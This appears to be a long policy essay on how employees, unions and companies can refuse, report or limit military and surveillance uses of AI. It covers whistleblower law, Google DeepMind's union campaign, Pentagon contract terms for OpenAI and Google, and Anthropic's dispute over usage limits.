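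A protected belief doesn't always excuse an employee from a task. Lillian Ladele, a registrar for a London council, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2009 that the council could require all its registrars to conduct them. Her case is a reminder that any right to refuse will also protect people who discriminate on grounds of conscience, or at least tempt them to invoke it.

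German law comes closer to a general right to refuse. In the late 1980s, researchers at a drug company were working on an anti-vomiting drug. A company document mentioned that the market would be larger if the drug could also treat radiation sickness after a nuclear war. Some researchers concluded that the drug might make nuclear war seem easier to fight and refused to continue, and the company dismissed them. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer must take an employee's conscience into account when it assigns work. Judges may ask whether the conflict of conscience is real and serious, but not whether the employee is right.

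The court then set limits. The protection depends on whether the employees should have foreseen the conflict when they took the job, how badly the employer needs them for this work, and whether similar conflicts are likely to recur. If the company has no other suitable work, it may still dismiss them. As with Title VII, large companies with many other projects have the greatest obligation to objectors, but they can also replace them most easily.

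The German ruling would help an engineer more than Pierce's exception, because she would not need to point to a statute against face matching. But the ruling did not keep such drugs off the market. The company's successor later sold one, granisetron, which has prevented nausea in many cancer patients during chemotherapy. The researchers had objected to a possible use of something mainly beneficial, as many engineers do when they object to general-purpose AI.

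### Reporting instead of refusing

An employee may do more good by telling someone with power what the company is doing. Four measures show how far the law protects her if she does: the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models) and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025.

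| Measure | What an employee may report | To whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as data protection and product safety, and since August 2026 the AI Act | Employer or public authority; the press in limited circumstances | National security, and harm that EU law allows |
| British act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | Employer or designated regulator; others on stricter conditions | Lawful surveillance that endangers nobody's health |
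| SB 53 | Breaches of the law itself, and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Most employees, and most harms short of catastrophe |
| Proposed US act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, and failure to deal with substantial and specific dangers | Employer, regulators, Congress | Loss of privacy or unfair treatment that breaks no federal law |

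If the engineer discovers that the police force keeps photographs of people it never charged, she can report it in Britain, because it may well breach a legal duty. If the force instead uses the matcher to identify everyone at a demonstration, and people stay away from the next one, she has nothing to report as long as the force has broken no law and endangered nobody's health. The EU directive is slightly broader, because it also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them.

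SB 53 gives narrow protection to employees who report dangers. It covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains the model may not qualify. The danger must also arise from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little help to a Google researcher worried about "any lawful use" terms.

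An older federal law gives employees of defence contractors somewhat more protection. It covers those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken, to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. It doesn't cover those who tell a newspaper, and disclosing classified information to one may be a crime. Buxtun's experience at Tuskegee suggests that complaints can fail when the only people allowed to hear them are officials who approve of the project.

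In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concern them are not yet regulated.

Limiting protection to reports of illegality makes sense because a regulator can investigate whether a company broke a rule, but can do little about a complaint that a lawful product is bad for society. If employees could disclose whatever they thought harmful, any engineer could reveal a company's secrets because of their politics. The proposed federal act is a compromise that would cover serious dangers as well as breaches of the law. It would help employees report a model that might assist terrorists. It would do less for people tracked by facial recognition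 or turned down by an unfair algorithm, because few of them are in physical danger.

### Google's lifetime gag

Whistleblower laws also don't protect most public criticism, and contracts can forbid it. When Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke out anyway, but told Breese that she had been ready for Google to fire her, and that being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies was a different kind of risk.

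Her interviews led British colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the company to Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Washington Post. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise the company. Google also removed the clause from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts did not change, and staff want Google to remove the clause from those too, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

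They have reason to insist, because a former employee could cite the executive's statement in her defence only after Google had sued her, and Google has withdrawn a public promise before. The statement also does not help current employees. Under British law, a contract cannot stop anyone from making a disclosure that the whistleblowing rules protect. So the clause mainly restricted what people could say about lawful conduct, such as the Pentagon deal, which is what many of Google's critics want to discuss.

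A single objector did much to bring about this real concession, which made it easier for everyone who leaves after her to speak out. As with the end of forced arbitration in 2019, no rival could undo it.

### The case for a right to refuse

Some campaigners want more than these scattered protections. The AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, recommended in its 2018 report that technology companies protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and employees who organise. It said workers should have a right to know what they are working on and be able to abstain from it without retaliation.

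Jack Poulson's experience at Google shows why employees need a legal right to refuse work. In his 2019 New York Times article, he describes a prototype that would apparently have let the Chinese government look up people's searches by their phone numbers. Executives replied that governments make such demands all the time, and asked employees where the demonstrable harm was. An employee who has to prove harm before anyone has used a system will usually fail, but a right to refuse would let her decline the work without that proof. Poulson went further and urged American legislators to adopt whistleblower protections like the EU's. He also favoured binding companies to human rights law.

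A right to refuse would be worth having for the people who use it, especially those who cannot risk objecting now. It would also remove a common excuse, because employees could no longer say that the company had forced them.

A legal right to refuse would probably do little to stop projects. Ortho had already offered Pierce roughly what AI Now recommends, a different project at the same salary, and it carried on developing the medicine. A company that has to respect objections will move the objector from the face matcher to the payroll system and move someone from payroll to the face matcher. If objectors stay and swap tasks, the company does not have to pay more to recruit replacements, unlike in the illustrative market for surveillance engineers. A right to refuse could therefore make refusal less effective by giving the company an orderly way to deal with it.

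Engineers' right to know what a system is for may be the more powerful of AI Now's proposals, because those who learn this early can warn colleagues, customers and legislators while there is still time to act. But companies would find this right hard to honour for general-purpose models and classified work.

### Would a licence help?

Licensing goes further than protecting employees who refuse, because it can also bind whoever would replace them. If the law let only licensed engineers build systems that identify people, and their professional code forbade them to build certain kinds, a manager could not hand the work to a more willing colleague, since either engineer would lose their licence for doing it.

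A licence can also supply the mandate that Pierce lacked. In 1982 appeal judges in the New Jersey Superior Court let a pharmacist sue the store that had dismissed him after a dispute over keeping its pharmacy open on 4 July. He had relied on a state regulation and his profession's code of ethics. Colorado's supreme court allowed a similar claim by an accountant in 1996, writing that a professional who must choose between her ethics and her job "is placed in an intolerable position", as quoted in *Preventing the Professional’s Impossible Choice*.

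The best evidence that such a duty can stop something comes from executions, which the American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales by its usual method only if an anaesthesiologist was present. The two who had agreed to attend withdrew on ethical grounds hours beforehand, and the state could not find a licensed professional to carry out the alternative method. It called off the execution and has not executed anyone since, although litigation and later a governor's moratorium account for most of that time. The doctors' refusal stopped the execution because the court had required medical professionals to take part.

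Software has nothing like this. Anyone may write code, and the body that ran the American licensing exam for software engineering withdrew it in 2019 because only 81 people had taken it in six years. If work isn't reserved for licensed engineers, a company could also send it to programmers abroad or give it to an AI system.

Even if legislators created the licence, engineers would still have to agree on what the code forbids. Pierce was a licensed physician, and she lost because the Hippocratic oath was too general to settle the matter. The dissenting judge thought more specific codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code, could have saved her case. Engineers would find it hard to write a code that specific about surveillance. In the 2019 survey, machine-learning researchers disagreed widely about surveillance work for intelligence agencies. A profession so divided might ban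 the worst uses, but it probably wouldn't ban a police database of custody photographs.

A legislature can also overrule the profession. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions. Two years later the state's supreme court ruled that it could not, because state law required a doctor to be present. An engineering board that forbade face matching could expect the same ruling wherever the law required police to use it.

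## Unions and bargaining over what gets built

Licensing engineers would require legislation, but employees can start a union themselves. If one engineer refuses to write the face matcher, her manager can give the work to a colleague, but a strike by the whole team leaves no colleague to ask. The union can also use members' dues to pay for lawyers and support strikers. Employers must by law negotiate with a recognised union, whereas Google was free to ignore the petitions of 2018 and 2026.

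Negotiations can also produce an agreement that the employer cannot drop on its own, unlike the weapons pledge that Google dropped. An American union can sue an employer that breaks a collective agreement. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it says in writing that it is. But terms about people's own jobs usually become part of each employee's contract, which courts will enforce. A British union could therefore fairly easily make a right to refuse military projects binding. A promise not to sell to armies at all would probably need a clause stating that it is legally binding.

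### Google DeepMind in London

Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters want an agreement of this kind. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. In May 2026, days after Google signed its Pentagon deal, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. Only CWU members took part, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), so the result doesn't show what the rest of the staff think, though many headlines called it a vote to unionise.

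The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. The staff behind the bid wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If everyone in the London office had that right, hundreds of people could refuse the same project, and managers might run out of willing staff.

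On 19 May Google declined voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had handed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to those who wanted a union and those who did not.

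On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that settles recognition disputes. According to Bot Mutiny, the application covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200. On 1 December Steinhorn still described the ballot as upcoming, and nobody had announced a date.

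Parliament has made these ballots easier to win. Since April 2026, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The old rules also required the support of 40 per cent of everyone eligible to vote. If 300 of 1,000 eligible people vote, the union now needs 151 votes instead of the 400 it would have needed before.

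The CAC can first accept the application only if at least 10 per cent of the group belong to the unions. The law firm Osborne Clarke says this threshold will stay until the government makes new regulations. The two sides must then agree on who is in the group, or the CAC decides for them. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, needed a CAC hearing on that question in October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

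#### Pay, hours and holidays

Even if the unions win recognition through the CAC, Google will not have to discuss the Pentagon with them. Recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and extends to other subjects only if the employer agrees. A CAC panel that imposes a bargaining procedure must keep to the same three subjects, according to the panel's *Method Decision* in a 2016 case. In May, Google's managers declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff told Steinhorn that management now argues they may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. Management is right that the law does not require Google to negotiate over these subjects, but Google could agree to do so.

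The unions would have to give Google a reason to agree. The CWU has mentioned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on products such as the Gemini assistant. Sofia Liguori, who helped with the union campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies cannot withstand strikes. DeepMind's researchers are also scarce enough that the company has not laid anyone off in years.

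British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, which makes a strike against a military contract risky. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal blocked the action because the union was protesting apartheid and had no trade dispute with the BBC. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A later judge doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute that way. Still, DeepMind's staff would probably be on safer legal ground striking for a right to refuse military work than against the Pentagon deal itself.

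### Getting into the building

A union needs members before it can do any of this, and Google's closure of internal forums has made its staff harder to reach. Since 30 October 2026, a new law has given British unions a right to enter workplaces to recruit, and to reach staff online through the employer's systems.

Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm that advises employers, explains how the right of access works. An employer has 15 working days to answer a union's request and another 25 to negotiate if it does not accept in full. After that, the union can ask the CAC to order access. The union does not have to show that it has any members at the workplace, and the CAC should refuse access entirely only where that is reasonable in all the circumstances. The model terms allow a visit or an online session up to once a week. An employer that keeps breaking an access agreement risks fines of up to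 £500,000. The national security exemption is narrow, so a company doing secret work may still have to offer the union a room away from sensitive areas.

On 2 November Google agreed to let the union Prospect meet its staff in person and online, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain, and Prospect hopes to sign up enough of them to seek recognition. The union wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Stan does not list military contracts among its aims.

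Employers may prefer a union of that sort, and the law that helps unions recruit also gives employers some influence over which union gets in. Lewis Silkin suggests that a company worried about one union could consider recognising a more moderate one, or giving it a statutory access agreement, because the CAC may then reasonably keep the first union out. Google has not recognised Prospect, and there is no evidence that it had this strategy in mind.

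### What American employers must discuss

American law would be less help to Google's staff in California. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from other lawful ones. Either side may hold out over a mandatory subject until the talks collapse. Either side may also raise other lawful subjects, but the other can decline to discuss them, and neither may block a contract over them. The employer in that case broke the law by refusing to sign a contract unless the union agreed to poll employees on the company's final offer before striking. The same rule would forbid a union at Google from rejecting every pay deal until the company gave up a military contract.

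*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) left little doubt that American employers need not bargain with unions over what they make. A cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed its 35 employees there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects of leaving, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to leave. It listed "product type and design" among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly. An American union would probably do better to ask for a right to decline assignments, because work rules and discipline are ordinary subjects of bargaining.

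Few American technology workers are in a position to bargain over what gets built. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that unions represent 3.7 per cent of people in computer and mathematical jobs. The Alphabet Workers Union is open to anyone at Google, but it does not represent a majority, so it cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

#### Whether the law should change

Jacki Silbermann, a Harvard law student writing for OnLabor, collects several arguments for requiring employers to bargain over the morality of their business. One is that labour law should bring employers and workers together and let them choose what to discuss. Another is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their lives, including decisions about what a company does with their work. She quotes a Google engineer who called it "gut-wrenching" when the company sold ICE the software she was proudest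 of.

Silbermann also sees problems with these arguments. If the law left the choice of bargaining subjects entirely open, scarce engineers might win concessions over products, but low-paid workers with high turnover would win very little. Silbermann concedes that an argument from individual conscience fits a union badly, because a union decides by majority. For example, a pacifist gains nothing if colleagues vote to keep a Pentagon contract.

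In 1981, the Supreme Court's main argument against a wider duty to bargain was that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a union could use the duty to delay decisions for reasons unrelated to their merits. Another objection, specific to military work, is that 1,000 engineers in London have no obvious right to stop an elected government from buying something lawful. This would be a strong objection to giving staff a veto, but it is weaker against a duty to bargain, because an employer can negotiate honestly and still say no.

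### The Lucas plan

The best-known attempt to bargain over products took place at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components that got about half its work from military orders. While the company was cutting jobs in the early 1970s, shop stewards, the workplace representatives elected by union members, formed a joint committee called the Combine across its 17 sites. In 1974 they met Tony Benn, the industry secretary, who encouraged them to work out what else the company could make. They wrote to about 180 outside experts, got hardly any useful answers, and sent a questionnaire to their own members instead.

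The resulting plan, published in January 1976, contained about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines, wind turbines, a hybrid petrol-electric car engine and a bus that could also run on rails. The stewards wanted products that met a social need and that the existing workforce had the skills to make. They intended to negotiate over the plan as they would over wages.

Management rejected the plan within months, saying that Lucas would stay in aerospace, the business it knew, and that its existing products, including the military ones, were already useful to society. It also refused to negotiate with the Combine, which it had never recognised, and told the stewards to use the established channels at each site. Ministers gave the stewards little more than sympathy, and national union officials were wary of a committee they did not control. The job cuts continued. In 1981 the company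 dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's leading authors.

Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid cars all became large industries, as the plan's admirers point out, but Lucas had no experience of those markets in 1976 and might not have been able to sell the products at a profit. Management never had to make that case in a negotiation because no law required one, and today's British rules still wouldn't.

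The Lucas stewards could also appeal to workers who cared nothing about disarmament, because the plan might save their jobs. Giving up the Pentagon contract would do nothing for a DeepMind researcher's pay or job security, so DeepMind's organisers have to rely much more on conscience.

### What organisers want, and what they win

In *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 American workplaces. Most of their campaigns put immediate demands such as fair pay and job security first, especially where workers were badly off. One contractor at a large technology company, a single parent, could not live on $19 an hour. But many organisers considered ethics inseparable from these demands. One data worker was infuriated to realise that the data they had labelled might have helped train weapons.

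The organisers reported winning gains including higher salaries, better healthcare, more time off and protection against intrusive monitoring. None of the gains that Sum and colleagues list involved cancelling a product or dropping a customer. The study probably overstates how much organisers in general care about ethics, because the researchers recruited partly through an activist network and at an organising conference. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns.

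Employers also found ways to obstruct or get rid of unions. One company shut down its internal chat system for several weeks after learning of a campaign. Another offered every employee a payment to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. Some unions disappeared when a new owner bought the company and treated the staff as new hires. A union's agreement may therefore last no longer than the union, so it may not outlive a voluntary pledge.

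Union members may not agree on what to ask for. Unite, one of the two unions at DeepMind, also represents workers at arms manufacturers and has campaigned to protect their jobs. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about AI's threat to humanity's survival than about contracts with war departments. If a union held a vote on a military contract, most members might support it, and the union's leaders might then have to defend it.

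The union would also cover only DeepMind's London staff. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly, and Google could send them any work the London staff refused. The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example, but even if they do, Palantir could still take the work.

Some of the people Sum and colleagues interviewed would rather bargain with a whole industry at once. They admire the Writers Guild of America, which struck against the major Hollywood studios in 2023 and won the same limits on AI from all of them. A similar agreement covering AI developers would come much closer to meeting the sixth condition, but no union of AI researchers has yet negotiated with any developer.

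Workers who use a system can bargain over it too. One organiser had met members of a nurses' union whose contract required transparency about the algorithms at their workplace. Such a clause binds the employer that buys the software, whichever company supplies it. It works best when the staff and the people affected want the same thing, as nurses and patients often do. Police officers have much less reason to bargain for the people in the custody photographs.

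## Company principles, contract terms and the question of who should decide

Google could quickly grant its DeepMind staff what their unions may spend years bargaining for. A company's refusal to do the work is also harder to get around than an engineer's, because a manager can give the engineer's task to a colleague. But the company still has to know what its customer is doing, afford to lose the business and stick to its decision. Even then, it can't stop a rival from taking the contract.

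### Principles, ethics boards and shareholders

A published principle lasts only as long as the company's executives want to keep it, and Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025. An ethics board at least adds people who can object when executives change their minds. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, had one of the more serious boards. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against letting police try out drones armed with Tasers, even in a small pilot. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, without waiting for the board's advice.

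Nine of the board's twelve members resigned within days. Smith paused the project at about the same time, after an outcry that went well beyond the board, so the resignations were not the only reason. The resignations also left the board without most of the people who had been willing to say no. In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

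An internal review can stop a project if executives let it. In February 2026, after an ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Two months later, it signed the classified AI deal with the Pentagon. Reviewers can easily see what is wrong with a drone swarm, but they have no particular use to review when a company sells a general-purpose model for any lawful purpose.

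Executives can also ignore a review. Before Google signed its Project Nimbus contract with Israel, it hired the consultancy BSR to assess the human rights risks. The Intercept reported in 2025 that BSR had recommended withholding machine-learning and AI tools. Google offered Israel such tools anyway.

Shareholders can put pressure on executives, but their resolutions on these subjects are usually advisory and usually fail. In 2019 a proposal that Amazon stop selling its face recognition software to governments received 2.4 per cent of shareholders' votes, and a milder proposal for an independent study received about 27 per cent. Google's two founders hold special shares in Alphabet that give them about half of the votes, so other investors can hardly win without them.

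### Microsoft, Nimbus and the power to cut off a customer

Contract terms are more binding than principles, but they bind the supplier as well as the customer. The Nimbus contract, for example, forbids Google and Amazon to cut off the Israeli government. In October 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the ban applies even if Israel breaks the companies' terms of service. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms and that the contract isn't aimed at classified or military work. Both accounts could be true. If so, Google has rules for Nimbus but no way to punish a ministry for breaking them.

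Microsoft had kept the power to withdraw, and it used that power after a report by the same three outlets in August 2025. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

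Employees, reporters and the company's own terms each contributed something different:

- Employees had been protesting against the Israeli contracts for more than a year, and in August 2025 some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft had already ordered a review, but in May it announced that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.
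- Reporters supplied the evidence that the review had missed. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence. Smith acknowledged that they had information Microsoft could not get, because of its privacy commitments to customers.
- Microsoft's terms of service already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, which gave it a legal basis for acting quickly. To confirm parts of the story, it checked its own business records without reading the customer's data.

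The terms had applied all along, and protest alone had not led Microsoft to enforce them. The reporting, which depended on leaks from insiders, seems to have done so. But without the terms, Microsoft would have had a scandal and no easy way out of the contract. Google and Amazon could face that problem under Nimbus. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and The Guardian's sources said its bid suffered because it rejected some of Israel's demands.

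The withdrawal did not end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August story, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

### The wording of the Pentagon deals

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials had already demanded these terms from Anthropic. The phrase permits a great deal. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that only a few statutes limit which weapons the American military can use. American agencies can also lawfully buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

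OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", then tried to add limits. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes parts of the contract. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control for a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid a model to direct it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy.

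After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, which was an improvement. But Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the word "intentionally" may undo the prohibition. For example, if an analyst asked the model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts through a large set of phone records, and the answer included 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was not intentionally monitoring any of them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same question about data collected incidentally.

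Google's terms look even weaker. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, which relayed another outlet's account that Reuters could not verify, both sides agree in the contract that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons unless people suitably oversee and control it. "Should not" reads more like a hope than a duty. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, in which case even mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate human oversight. The agreement also states that it "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". A Google spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* that giving access to commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national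 security.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include at least some guarantee about domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

Researcher Alex Turner's 25-page proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, sets out the terms Turner thought Google should have asked for. It would require a person to exercise real control over each decision to use force. A system that suggests targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them would not meet this requirement, even if someone approved every target. The proposal would also forbid using AI to profile people from bulk data unless investigators already had specific facts about the individual. If a government demanded "all lawful use", the company would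 ask to see the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance.

| Terms | Limits on use | What the supplier can do about a misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nimbus, 2021 | Google says its normal terms apply | May not cut off the service |
| Anthropic's terms before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Cannot see it or block it by technical means |
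| OpenAI, 2026 | All lawful purposes, but no intentional domestic surveillance and some human control of weapons | Block it with filters, or terminate |
| Google, 2026 | Any lawful purpose; "should not be used for" two others | No veto, and must adjust filters on request |
| Turner's proposal | Human control over each use of force, no profiling from bulk data | Suspend the service for sensitive uses |

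Turner made his proposal mild in other ways so that Google might accept it. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the sales side, would assess sensitive contracts within ten business days, or twenty with an extension. It couldn't block a contract, and if the chief executive overruled it, the only consequence would be that the override was counted in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. That would have made it harder for Google to drop a promise quietly, but the report would go to the same employees whose petitions Google had ignored.

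Even a well-written clause is hard to enforce against a government. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that a federal contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Some AI deals seem to use a more flexible type of agreement, which includes even that procedure only if the parties negotiated it. A company can terminate the contract, as OpenAI says it would, but by then the misuse has happened. The Pentagon may also keep using the technology against the company's wishes. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using its Claude models during the war with Iran, the administration would have used government powers to keep them until it had a replacement.

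### Filters and auditors

A technical control can stop a misuse as it happens, which a contract can't. OpenAI keeps its Pentagon models behind filters that it says it fully controls and can update. Tillipman thinks the filters may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. But the agreement also gives the Pentagon a right to all lawful uses, and she asks which provision would take precedence if a filter blocked one. Hegseth's memo suggests he would favor the Pentagon's right, because it told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the government would accept the filters if the models were good enough, and predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

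Outside auditors might tell a company whether its controls work. In September 2026 several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

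The audits could still help, because outsiders may notice careless testing or weak security that the staff have got used to. But auditing a developer's internal controls doesn't show what the Pentagon does with the model. Turner's neutral auditor would have checked whether the customer kept to limits on its use, and would have needed the Pentagon's agreement. Palantir, which runs the Maven targeting system, is not among the six companies. The accord is also voluntary, so it has the same weakness as Google's principles, although breaking a promise to the president may have worse consequences for a company than breaking one to employees.

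### Anthropic as an objector

Anthropic went further than any other leading AI company in 2026 by refusing the Pentagon's terms altogether. It still accepted military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets in Iran through Maven. The two uses Anthropic excluded were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

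In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth met him on 24 February, called the concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

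The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Most individual objectors risk one job, but Anthropic told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

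The Pentagon's fears had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An officer relying on a system during a battle doesn't want to wonder whether the supplier approves.

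But Anthropic had much less control than those fears implied. The California judge wrote that the limits were "purely contractual". The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, so it had no direct way of knowing whether the military was respecting the two limits. A company, like an engineer who writes one component, can fail to meet the condition of knowing what its work is for.

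#### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it, and so far has won one case and lost the other. The California case concerned a procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On 27 August 2026 the judge ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She was not persuaded that Anthropic was a threat. Hegseth had just considered declaring Claude essential to national security, and the day after he signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

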